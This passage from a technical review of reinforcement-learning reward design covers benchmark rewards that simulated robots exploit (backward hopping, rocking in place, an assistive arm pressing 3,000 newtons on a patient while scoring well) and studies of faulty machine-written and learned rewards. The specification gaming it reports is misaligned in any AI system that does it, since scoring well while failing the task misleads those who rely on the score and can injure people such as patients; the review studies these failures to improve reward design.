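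The tunnel term is 1 inside the tunnel and 0 outside it. A robot that stays in place inside the tunnel, holding the crawling pose, can earn 0.6 per step, or 600 points over a whole run. That is 86% of the return that counts as success.

### Robots that follow a script

Strange movement in a trained robot could still come from the learning algorithm, since algorithms often settle on odd solutions. To rule this out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned at least 75% of the reference reward. Neither policy was learned, so the high returns must come from the reward function. Knox and colleagues used the same kind of test when they added up the rewards for a parked car and a crashed one.

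By the formula, a calm walk should score at least as well as the backward hop, and the scripts do not show that natural walking would score lower. The reward's fault is that it barely distinguishes the two, so the gait depends on what the algorithm happens to find first.

The backward hop also shows that the benchmark's definition of forward speed is ambiguous. Sferrazza and colleagues describe it in one place as speed along a fixed direction in the world, and in another as speed in the direction the robot faces. A robot hopping backwards would earn little under the second definition, so the code presumably uses the first. Switching to the second would remove the reward for hopping backwards, but hopping forwards would still score well.

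Rocking in place is best explained as an exploit of the crawling reward. The robot earns reward for its pose and also for speed whenever it rocks forward, but it loses almost nothing extra when it rocks back. The bicycle that circled its starting point exploited the same asymmetry. BIRD compares methods on these tasks by average forward speed over the whole run, which would be about zero for a rocking robot but still high for a hopping one.

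Scripts of good behaviour were a much weaker test. While developing their own method, the researchers checked whether each candidate reward gave a scripted expert a higher return than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, even though existing methods still had room to improve on these tasks. Almost any reward scores an expert above random movement, but a faulty reward is more likely to misrank a script that does the wrong thing competently.

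### Three thousand newtons on a patient's arm

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong et al., 2025) simulates a robot arm that helps a patient with tasks such as feeding and toothbrushing. In the scratching task, the robot should press on a spot on the patient's arm with 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object, while moving at 0.1 metres per second. One policy in the BIRD study earned at least 75% of the reference reward even though at one point it pressed with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

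The robot earns up to 1 point per step for holding its tool near the spot. Within 10 centimetres of it, the robot also earns a scratching reward that depends on its speed $v$ and force $f$:

$$4 \times \left(\frac{v}{0.1}\, e^{-v/0.1}\right) \times \left(\frac{f}{3}\, e^{-f/3}\right)$$

The scratching reward peaks at 0.54 at the intended speed and force, so the robot earns more for having its tool in the right place than for scratching well. At 3,000 newtons the scratching reward is practically zero, the same as if the robot weren't touching the arm, and it never becomes negative. In a run of 1,000 steps, one step of crushing the arm therefore loses the robot at most 0.54 points.

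Hinckeldey and colleagues provide a separate preference reward. Unlike the task reward, it has a feature for whether the force is within the range the patient prefers, which is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons by default. It also includes a preferred range of speeds and a penalty for poking the patient repeatedly. The table compares the two rewards' values for force alone, as a share of the most that force can contribute.

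| Force | Task reward | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 newtons | 0% | 4% |
| 1.5 newtons | 82% | 100% |
| 3 newtons | 100% | 100% |
| 6 newtons | 74% | 0.2% |
| 12 newtons | 20% | 0% |
| 3,000 newtons | 0% | 0% |

Pressing twice as hard as intended still earns about three-quarters of the maximum under the task reward, but almost nothing under the preference reward. The scratching policy did poorly on the preference reward. A single spike in force could hardly explain this, so the policy's force, speed or number of touches was probably wrong for much of the run.

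Even the preference reward would not make a robot especially careful to avoid injury, because its force term has the same value at 12 newtons as at 3,000. Encouraging that care would require a penalty that keeps growing with force. The simulator may also exaggerate brief peaks in force, since it models the arm as a rigid body without soft tissue.

Patients also differ in how hard they want to be scratched. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained robots with five simulated patients, chosen to have unusual preferences, and tested them with 625 others. The robots did much worse with the new patients, almost entirely because they adapted poorly to new preferences. Even after adding the right feature, the designer still has to find out what range of force each person prefers.

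### What the raters could see

For the wider comparison, the two raters watched 257 clips from 22 tasks and judged how fully each robot had achieved its task. They did not know which method produced each clip, but both co-wrote the study and knew its purpose. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, interpreted like Kendall's tau-b.

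| Suite | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (tabletop robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) |

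The overall averages nearly match only because the errors in two suites cancel. On HumanoidBench, the score is the reference reward, which was well above the ratings because it gave points to robots that the raters didn't think were walking or crawling. On Assistax, the ratings were too high. The robot's arm reached the patient and looked plausible, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right spot.

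The low correlation for HumanoidBench is therefore evidence against the reward, while the one for Assistax is mostly evidence against judging by video. The Assistax correlation does not test the reference reward, because the score in this comparison is the researchers' own measure, the share of steps in which the tool is at its target with suitable contact.

Two raters are enough to show that flailing isn't walking, but their ratings are unreliable for subtler differences in style. On the clips both of them watched, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

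### How often machine-written rewards go wrong

Language models can also write faulty rewards. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counts such failures on 20 tasks for a simulated robot hand. It defines specification gaming as earning a high reward while failing the task, and optimization collapse as learning almost nothing because the reward gives no useful signal.

| Method | Specification gaming | Optimization collapse |
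|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

URDP combines a language model with a statistical search for good weights. That may be why it failed less often, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. With both methods, the hand was at least twice as likely to learn nothing from a written reward as to learn an exploit. In one exploit, the hand was supposed to open a pair of scissors, and the language model had included a reward for the scissors being open. The hand held them slightly open and kept collecting that reward without finishing the task.

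These percentages are not comparable with the nine unnatural humanoids out of nine, because Yang and colleagues count only robots that fail the task, so a robot that succeeds in an unacceptable way doesn't appear in either column. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports such robots on another HumanoidBench task, in which the robot should walk up to a package and gently push it to a target. Robots trained on either the benchmark's hand-written reward or one written by Eureka kicked or threw the package. The success measure records only whether the package ends up close enough to the target, so throwing it there counts the same as pushing it.

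Lee and colleagues therefore used a vision-language model to score each stage of the task from video of the trained robots and describe what went wrong, so that the next reward could correct it. With this feedback, the robot learned to push the package. They measured the improvement across tasks with a second vision-language model instead of human raters, so both the feedback and the evaluation are limited by what video shows.

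Those limits showed in the BIRD study, where the method performed less consistently on Assistax and HumanoidBench than on simpler tasks. On high-scoring clips, a vision-language model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. A robot pressing too hard on an arm is harder to see on video than one throwing a package. The study recommends giving a vision-language model the measurements the task depends on, such as speed, along with the video.

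## Finding features that the designer left out

The humanoid's walking reward has no feature for how the robot moves its legs, so fitting new weights to people's preferences could hardly have separated walking from hopping. If the best-fitting weights still misrank many pairs, a feature may be missing, as with the timid racing preferences, but the poor fit does not identify which one. Researchers have looked for missing features in the settings that designers test, in people's choices, and in lists written by language models.

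### The written reward as evidence

A designer usually checks a reward in a few settings she has in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what she wants only in those settings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) turns this idea into a method. The robot uses the reward weights the designer wrote to estimate how likely each possible set of true weights is.

In their example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot comes to lava, which the reward does not account for, and if it follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

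The method assumes that the designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the training map, as measured by her true weights:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the written weights and $w^*$ for the true ones. The term $\phi(\tilde w)$ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ on the training map, and β sets how good a designer we assume she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of true weights:

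$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w^*)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \phi(w')\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the rewards she could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes. The shortcut takes 6 steps, 3 of them on grass, and the detour takes 9 steps, all on dirt. The designer sets a reward of −1 per step and a further −2 per grass square, so the shortcut returns −12, the detour returns −9, and the robot takes the detour. We think her true grass weight is either −2 or −0.5 and her true lava weight is either −10 or +10, with all four combinations equally likely.

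If the true grass weight is −2, the detour is better by 3 points. With β = 1 and only one possible reward for each route, she writes the one that leads to the detour with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95. If the true grass weight is −0.5, the shortcut is better by 1.5 points, and that probability is 0.18. Because she wrote the reward that leads to the detour, the probability of −2 rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.18) = 84%.

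Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula. The 0.95 and the 0.18 are the same whether lava is worth −10 or +10. The designer would have written the same reward in either case, so the probability of each stays at 50%.

The same reasoning applies to a feature that the designer did include. In the flight-booking example, a written price of 4 dollars is evidence that an hour is worth more than 3 dollars, but not that it is worth 4 rather than 40.

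### Acting on an unknown weight

Knowing that the lava weight is uncertain helps only if the robot accounts for that uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a new map has a direct route of 6 steps, 2 of them across lava, and a detour of 10 steps on dirt. The lava weight averages to 0 over the two possibilities, so the direct route has an average reward of −6 and the detour has −10. A robot that maximizes average reward therefore drives through the lava.

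Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route whose worst result under those weights is highest. The direct route could return −26, so the robot takes the detour. It would also take the detour if the unfamiliar squares were gold and the direct route actually returned 14. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and suggest asking the designer.

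"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had given it no weight in the reward. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 raw measurements for each square. In both versions, it avoided lava more often than a robot that followed the designer's reward literally.

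When the designer computed the reward directly from the raw measurements, the inference method worked about as well as in the easier version. All the methods did much worse when she first trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on those labels. The robot that followed the reward literally did worse because there was a good chance that the classifier had labelled at least one lava square as the target. The inference method did worse because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, and also estimate how uncertain that explanation was.

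Another test used two sensors that agreed on every training map. On the test maps, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Rewards based on either sensor explained the designer's choice equally well, so the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. This can catch an ontological error if the robot has a second measure to compare with the faulty one.

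Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used no human designers; they drew the written rewards at random in the easier version and fixed one themselves in the harder version. The method also requires that some weighted sum of the measurements come close to the true reward. They give the example of terrain described only by its colour values, for which probably no weighted sum would come close.

### Searching for roads on which a reward fails

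Making a robot avoid everything unfamiliar does not change its reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same inference to help the designer improve the reward. She writes one that works on a few test roads, and the method infers which true weights are still plausible. It then searches for a new road that would help distinguish between them and shows her how the car drives there, so that she can revise the reward.

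The method scores each road by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Suppose eight sets of weights are equally plausible. On one road, all eight would make the car brake, so watching it brake rules out none of them. On another, four would make it overtake and four would make it wait. Once the designer shows which she prefers, only four remain, and the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2.

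He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane between other cars and traffic cones. The reward has six features: speed, control effort, lane position, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. They compared the roads their method chose with random roads and with the most crowded ones. Their method led to significantly better rewards than either alternative in tests with simulated designers, whose true reward was known.

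He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. On separate test roads, they counted instances of seven kinds of bad driving, including collisions, stopping and leaving the track. Rewards designed on the roads that the method chose led to the fewest instances.

Traffic density was a poor predictor of where a reward fails. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. On some of the roads that experts rated most strongly as edge cases, the car broke none of the seven rules but narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for broken rules would not have found these cases.

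The designer may also notice from a near miss that a feature is missing. If no weights on the six features make the car leave enough room, she has to add a seventh. The method can then calculate the new feature for all the earlier designs and repeat the inference with one more weight. If the new feature never mattered on the earlier roads, its weight is as uncertain as the weight on lava. The driving experiments used the six given features, so we don't know how often designers would think of the right feature to add.

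The search takes a lot of computation because, in every round, the computer has to plan a drive for each plausible set of weights on each candidate road. The search also needs a simulator whose roads include the situations the car will later encounter.

### One learned feature for each driver

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, let a neural network supply the missing feature, so nobody has to think of it. They started with four hand-written driving features: staying in the lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding the other car. To these they added a fifth, the output of a small network:

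$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + w_4 f_4 + w_5\, f_{\text{net}}$$

The network receives the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. Training adjusts both the network and the five weights to predict the person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model.

Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of short simulated drives that a program chose based on their earlier answers, then 75 pairs that were the same for everyone. Katz and colleagues trained each driver's network on 70 of the first 100 answers, used the other 30 to pick the best networks, and tested on the 75 shared pairs.

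The learned feature improved predictions of the test answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The four hand-written features had already predicted the remaining driver's answers more accurately than any other driver's. Adding more learned features made little further difference.

Katz and colleagues plotted one driver's learned feature against its inputs. It had a sharp peak for driving straight along the road and fell quickly to its minimum as the car turned away. The hand-written heading feature measures the right quantity for this driver but uses the wrong curve. It is a sine curve, which is nearly flat at the top, so a car pointing 30 degrees off the road still gets 87% of the maximum.

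The feature was also low near the other car and off the road, and highest just to the left of that car. Katz and colleagues interpret this as a preference for keeping up with traffic. None of the four hand-written features could express this preference, because the collision feature only penalises being close.

The features the network can find depend on its inputs. It received only the distance to the other car, so it could not distinguish driving in front from driving behind. When Katz and colleagues added an input for whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, the same driver's feature showed a preference for being in front, though this did not happen for everyone. All the inputs also describe a single moment, so a dislike of sudden swerves would be hard to learn from them, because a swerve is a change from one moment to the next.

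The choice of clips is another limit, because the program picked the pairs using only the four hand-written features. If a driver cared about something that those features ignore, the clips would differ in it only by chance.

With the hand-written features alone, the best drive was almost the same for every driver except one, who had often chosen drives in which the car went backwards. With the learned feature, the best drives varied somewhat more, and they stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the driver whose answers it had not helped predict. It is therefore worth comparing the two fits on new answers before using the learned feature. The comparison also gives a rough measure of how much the hand-written list leaves out.

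### A tree that ignores the edge of the track

Finding out what the network had learned required plotting its output. A decision tree is easier to read. It applies a series of tests to each state, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and the results lead to an end point called a leaf, which holds a reward.

Ordinary trees are hard to train by gradient descent because a small change to a question usually doesn't change any answers. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use trees that assign a probability to each answer. During training, the reward is the average of all the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. After training, the reward can be taken from the most likely leaf alone, which makes it easier to trace.

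Kalra and Brown tried this on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. The true reward is 1 point per step while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. They recorded runs of 200 steps with random actions, compared the runs using the true reward, and trained a tree with three questions and four leaves on those comparisons.

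In the resulting tree, small pole angles lead to a reward of 1, and no question clearly marks the limits of the track. When the cart moves at random, the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches those limits, so the runs contained little evidence that the cart's position affected the reward.

The table shows the average true score of agents trained on each reward, out of 200.

| Reward | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts near the limit |
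|---|---|---|
| Tree, likeliest leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The tree's agents scored perfectly from the usual starting position, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong. Kalra and Brown could see the fault in the tree before training any agent, but the same fault in the neural network showed only after they had trained agents and started them near the limit.

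Larger trees lose much of this advantage. In a grid world where handwritten digits from 0 to 3 stood for the rewards, a tree with three questions was easy to interpret, and agents trained on its most likely leaf earned 95% of the best possible return. For digits from 0 to 9, agents trained on a deeper tree still earned 93%, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to say how the tree sorted the digits. On two Atari games, agents trained on trees typically scored below those trained on a neural network.

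### Reading a reward for chasing an aircraft

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) use a tree of ordinary yes-or-no questions, each about a single measured quantity. With help from aerospace engineers, they defined 30 such quantities for a simulated fast jet, including altitude, roll, thrust and distance from another aircraft. The learning algorithm has to select the ones that matter.

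They build the tree in four steps:

1. Estimate a return for every recorded flight from the preferences, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Give each leaf the average return per step of the flights that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there.
3. Keep adding the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences.
4. Remove questions that contribute too little to justify a larger tree.

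For example, suppose one flight averages −0.5 per step and spends 2 steps in a leaf, while another averages −1.5 and spends 6 steps there. The leaf's reward is (2 × −0.5 + 6 × −1.5)/8 = −1.25.

In one task, the jet has to chase an aircraft that turns at random. The true reward is

$$R = -\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times \text{roll} + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\big)$$

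where sight error is the angle between the jet's nose and the other aircraft, and the last bracket is 1 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. Bewley and colleagues used this formula in place of a pilot to answer 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights. The best tree had 17 leaves.

In rough terms, the tree's reward for one 20-second flight rises over the first 16 seconds, as the jet closes to between 43.3 and 73 units from the other aircraft. It then falls sharply when the jet drops below an altitude of 50.

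The tree uses all four quantities in the true reward. A designer who had forgotten the altitude limit would find it in the tree as an explicit rule, with the correct threshold. Bewley and colleagues can also trace the rule to its evidence. Only four flights went below an altitude of 50 in that part of the tree. In all 49 comparisons between one of them and a flight that passed through the neighbouring leaf, the preferred flight was the one that stayed higher.

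Reading the tree also shows what it failed to learn. The true reward is highest at a distance of 20, but the smallest distance threshold in any question is 43.3. Distances of 5, 20 and 40 units therefore get the same answer to every distance question, although the true reward subtracts 15, 0 and 20 points at those distances. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few comparisons bore on this difference, and suggest choosing comparisons more actively.

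The tree also contains quantities that the true reward does not use, such as how fast the gap between the aircraft is changing. These may help an agent learn, as reward shaping does, or may only correlate with good flying. A designer should therefore treat a quantity in a tree as a candidate for the reward and ask people about it before adding it.

None of this hurt the agents trained on this tree, which did slightly better than agents that used the true reward directly. Agents trained on typical trees did a little worse. For the chase, the median loss was 4% of the performance gap between agents that used the true reward and random flying. Performance held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong. This is encouraging for use with real pilots, though none took part.

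### Features from a conversation between language models

All the methods so far that learn from preferences need recorded runs, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a two-stage method that doesn't need them.

In the first stage, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They list what people might care about, drop whatever the environment does not measure, and write the rest as short programs. For an epidemic, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the restrictions, and hospital capacity. A language model also guesses the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a whole run.

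The second stage draws random totals within those ranges and treats each set of totals as an imagined trajectory. A person then compares pairs of these trajectories, deciding, for example, whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. The trajectories in each pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare. EARS fits weights to the person's answers to produce a reward for the real environment.

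Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the epidemic, glucose and traffic tasks that Pan and colleagues used. They scored each reward by TAC against a known true reward, on 500 real runs. In the first two columns of results, a language model given a very detailed description of the true reward either wrote a reward directly or answered the questions for EARS. In the last column, a stand-in for the true reward gave 2,000 answers with some random errors.

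| True reward | Model writes the reward | EARS, model answers | EARS, stand-in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Traffic, mean speed | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

EARS helped most where direct writing did badly. But the last column probably overstates how well EARS did, because the researchers trained the stand-in to reproduce the true reward's ranking of the same 500 runs they later used for the test. They needed a stand-in because the true reward can't score imagined trajectories. The column in which a language model answers does not have this problem.

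EARS scored lower when the true reward was more complicated. For a traffic reward that combines speed, safe gaps and gentle acceleration, it scored 0.20 with a language model's answers, barely above the 0.17 for direct writing. For the epidemic reward that includes political cost, it scored 0.32 with a language model's answers and 0.73 with the stand-in's. Political cost applies only when the government tightens restrictions while infections are low, so separate totals for infections and restrictions would miss it. This could explain the lower scores, but they don't prove it.

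When the researchers skipped the first stage and asked about the environment's 96 raw measurements in the glucose task, the scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for health risk and from 0.71 to 0.07 for cost. Many of those measurements have nothing to do with anyone's goals, and the method wasted questions on them.

No person has yet answered EARS's questions. Some imagined trajectories could never happen, such as an epidemic that fades without restrictions or immunity, and people may find these hard to compare.

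### The weights that a set of answers leaves open

Shi and Knox's design procedure uses a series of questions to narrow the feasible region, the set of weights that fits every answer so far. Each question presents two invented outcomes, chosen so that either answer removes about half of the region.

With two features, fitting a reward to preferences is like guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range. In the driving example that introduced preference fitting, two answers put the distance that offsets a crash between 20 and 800 metres. The next question is whether the person would accept a crash for an extra 410 metres, the midpoint. Ten such questions narrow the range from 780 metres to less than one metre. With more features, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

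The region also shows which features the answers have left underspecified, meaning that their weights could still take very different values. If EARS assumes error-free answers, it can check this by calculating the smallest and largest difference in return between the two sides of a possible question that any feasible weights allow. If the smallest is negative and the largest is positive, the answers so far do not determine which side is better, so the question is worth asking.

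Suppose every epidemic question so far has varied only critical cases and restrictions. The weight on policy changes could then be anything from −1 to 1. Two imagined runs that are identical except that one has 5 policy changes and the other has 25 could differ in reward by up to 20 points in either direction. EARS would ask about that pair before a pair whose order is already certain. The weight on lava was underspecified in the same way, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot could not query a person about it.

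This check covers only features on the list, but a missing feature can show up as a contradiction between answers. Suppose a passenger accepts one hard stop to gain 100 metres on an empty road, but refuses the same trade beside a cyclist. If the only features are distance and hard stops, no weights fit both answers, so the feasible region is empty. Adding the distance to the nearest cyclist as a feature would resolve the contradiction.

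Shi and Knox's method would never produce that contradiction. It asks only questions whose answers the region doesn't already determine, so some weights always fit the next answer. They present this as an advantage because it avoids conflicting data, but it also hides a missing feature. The invented outcomes consist only of listed features, so the cyclist would never appear in a question. One mistaken answer can also permanently rule out the right weights. Repeating a few questions with recorded runs would be an easy way to check for both problems.

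Before the questions, their method guards against omissions by having the designer ask why each objective matters until she reaches one that matters for its own sake. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time. She then chooses measurable quantities for these basic objectives, and an algorithm uses a diagram of what causes what to pick the cheapest set that covers the objectives. It drops a quantity if those already chosen account for all its causes, which reduces double counting.

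A complete list of objectives can still contain a poor measure. Shi and Knox, for example, measure collisions by peak acceleration, which would also penalise a hard stop that prevents a collision. They report no experiments with their procedure.

### What each method needs and can find

The methods differ most in where a missing feature could come from. In the table, as in Pan and colleagues' classification, ontological errors include features that are missing altogether.

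| Method | What it needs | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The written reward, the settings the designer tested, and measurements that distinguish new things from familiar ones | Scope; ontological if a second measure exists |
| Assisted reward design | A simulator with varied settings and a designer who keeps revising | Misweighting and scope; ontological if the designer recognises it |
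| Learned neural feature | About 100 comparisons per person, and inputs that contain the missing quantity | Ontological |
| Reward tree | Hundreds of comparisons and a long list of measured quantities | Misweighting and ontological |
| EARS | A task description, a list of what the environment measures, and 1,000 to 2,000 answers | Misweighting; ontological if a language model thinks of the feature |
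| Feasible region | A finished list of features and consistent answers | Misweighting |

In the taxi example, the company measures comfort by how often its cars brake, so the cars learn to swerve. A reward tree could reveal that passengers dislike swerving if sideways acceleration is among the measured quantities and some of the clips show a car swerving. EARS would find this dislike only if a language model lists swerving in the first stage, because questions about braking totals cannot reveal it.

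The company that records close passes only on main roads needs a different remedy. Preferences between clips expose this error only if some of the clips show side streets. Assisted reward design could propose a side street as a test, and inverse reward design could make the car cautious there. To be cautious around cyclists on side streets, the car still needs a sensor that measures its distance from them there.

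## When the learned reward is the one that is wrong

In the driving example, a crash cancels 10 metres of progress under the hand-written reward and 300 metres under the fitted one. At least one of these rewards is wrong, but we can't tell which from the difference alone. The designer may have guessed badly, but fitted rewards can also be wrong, even when they predict people's choices almost perfectly.

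### High accuracy and failed agents

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three tasks whose true reward they knew. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In another task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. A computer compared pairs of runs using the true reward, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained some agents on the learned reward and others on the true one.

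| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from the learned reward, not the learning algorithm. In Reacher, the failed agents averaged a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, while the agents that usually reached the target averaged 3.4. The learned reward also gave the worse agents the higher return in the other two tasks.

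The feeding robot shows how such an error can go unnoticed. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Suppose the spoon starts 30 centimetres in front of the mouth and earns 1 point per centimetre towards the back of the head. A run that stops 10 centimetres short earns 20 points and one that reaches the mouth earns 30, so the reward ranks these two correctly. But a run that continues to 20 centimetres behind the mouth earns 50. Hardly any recorded run went there, so the test pairs could not reveal the mistake, but an agent trained on the reward would earn more by going there.

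*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error in the learned reward guarantees a nearly optimal policy, but that no single error rate is low enough for every dataset. The main problem is that training takes the agent to states that were rare in the data.

Tien and colleagues also tested Lunar Lander, using the simulator's reward to make the comparisons. The learned reward ranked 94.3% of new pairs correctly, but agents trained on it averaged a true return of −747, compared with 179 for agents trained on the simulator's reward. Because the simulator's reward defined what counted as correct, any mismatch was an error in the learned reward.

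### Distractors, noise, hidden state and model size

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and motor effort. The network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. These are distractor features, which don't affect the true reward but can correlate with it. In the recorded runs, fast movement correlated slightly with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the agent could spin its arm so much faster than in any recorded run that the speed term outweighed the rest of the learned reward. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance in Reacher. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the network had misused a feature that does affect the true reward.

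Tien and colleagues found that label noise made agents perform far worse without lowering the learned reward's accuracy on new pairs. They simulated a person who sometimes chose the worse of two runs, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. Adding more of these noisy comparisons seemed to make the agents perform even worse.

Hidden state is information that the labeller uses to judge behaviour but the reward model doesn't have. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward led to 97% success, but removing the measurements of the food cut this to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without those measurements, so they were needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

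A larger network did not reliably fix the problem. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and about 0.7 means unrelated. The larger network's reward was slightly closer on the recorded runs (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the states that agents visited during training (0.71 against 0.60). Larger networks did steadily help with feeding when there were enough comparisons.

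None of these remedies was enough for the itch-scratching task. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had the necessary measurements but never learned to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched. Writing such a feature by hand may therefore produce a better reward than leaving a network to discover it.

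In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately made colour a distractor. A robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was red in all the training comparisons. A reward learned from camera images ranked 83% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, and 17% after the researchers swapped them. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the reward responded to colour and ignored size.

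They then attached a reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison. A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents runs. Training pushes the network to base its predicted preference on the difference between the runs along that direction, and to treat the runs as equal in other respects. After training on four related tasks, accuracy under the colour swap rose to 96% with reasons, compared with 53% without them. A program supplied the reasons, and people's explanations would be less tidy.

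### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

Researchers often learn a reward and train an agent at the same time. The agent produces runs, a labeller compares them, the reward changes and the agent trains further. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent's good behaviour at the end of this process shows that the reward is good. They froze the finished reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

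HalfCheetah, one of McKinney and colleagues' tasks, requires a simulated two-legged body to run forwards. They trained the original agent for between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. With longer training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the reward learned from its runs did worse. A well-trained agent produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons contained little information about bad ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward therefore gave poor guidance to an untrained agent, whose runs are all bad.

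The gap in the data is clearer in their second task. A grid has two halves joined by a narrow opening, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The original agents rarely went outside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the reward there, and the network sometimes assigned high rewards to outside squares by accident. Some new agents did better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five separately trained networks, these accidental rewards shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

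These tasks are simple, and a computer did the labelling. In a smaller grid, training the original agent for longer did not cause this harm. But *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had already reported the same failure in more complex games. They froze the learned rewards from successful runs on nine games and trained new agents on them. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents scored much worse than the originals. Their return under the learned reward kept rising while their game score collapsed.

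### Means that earn reward as if they were ends

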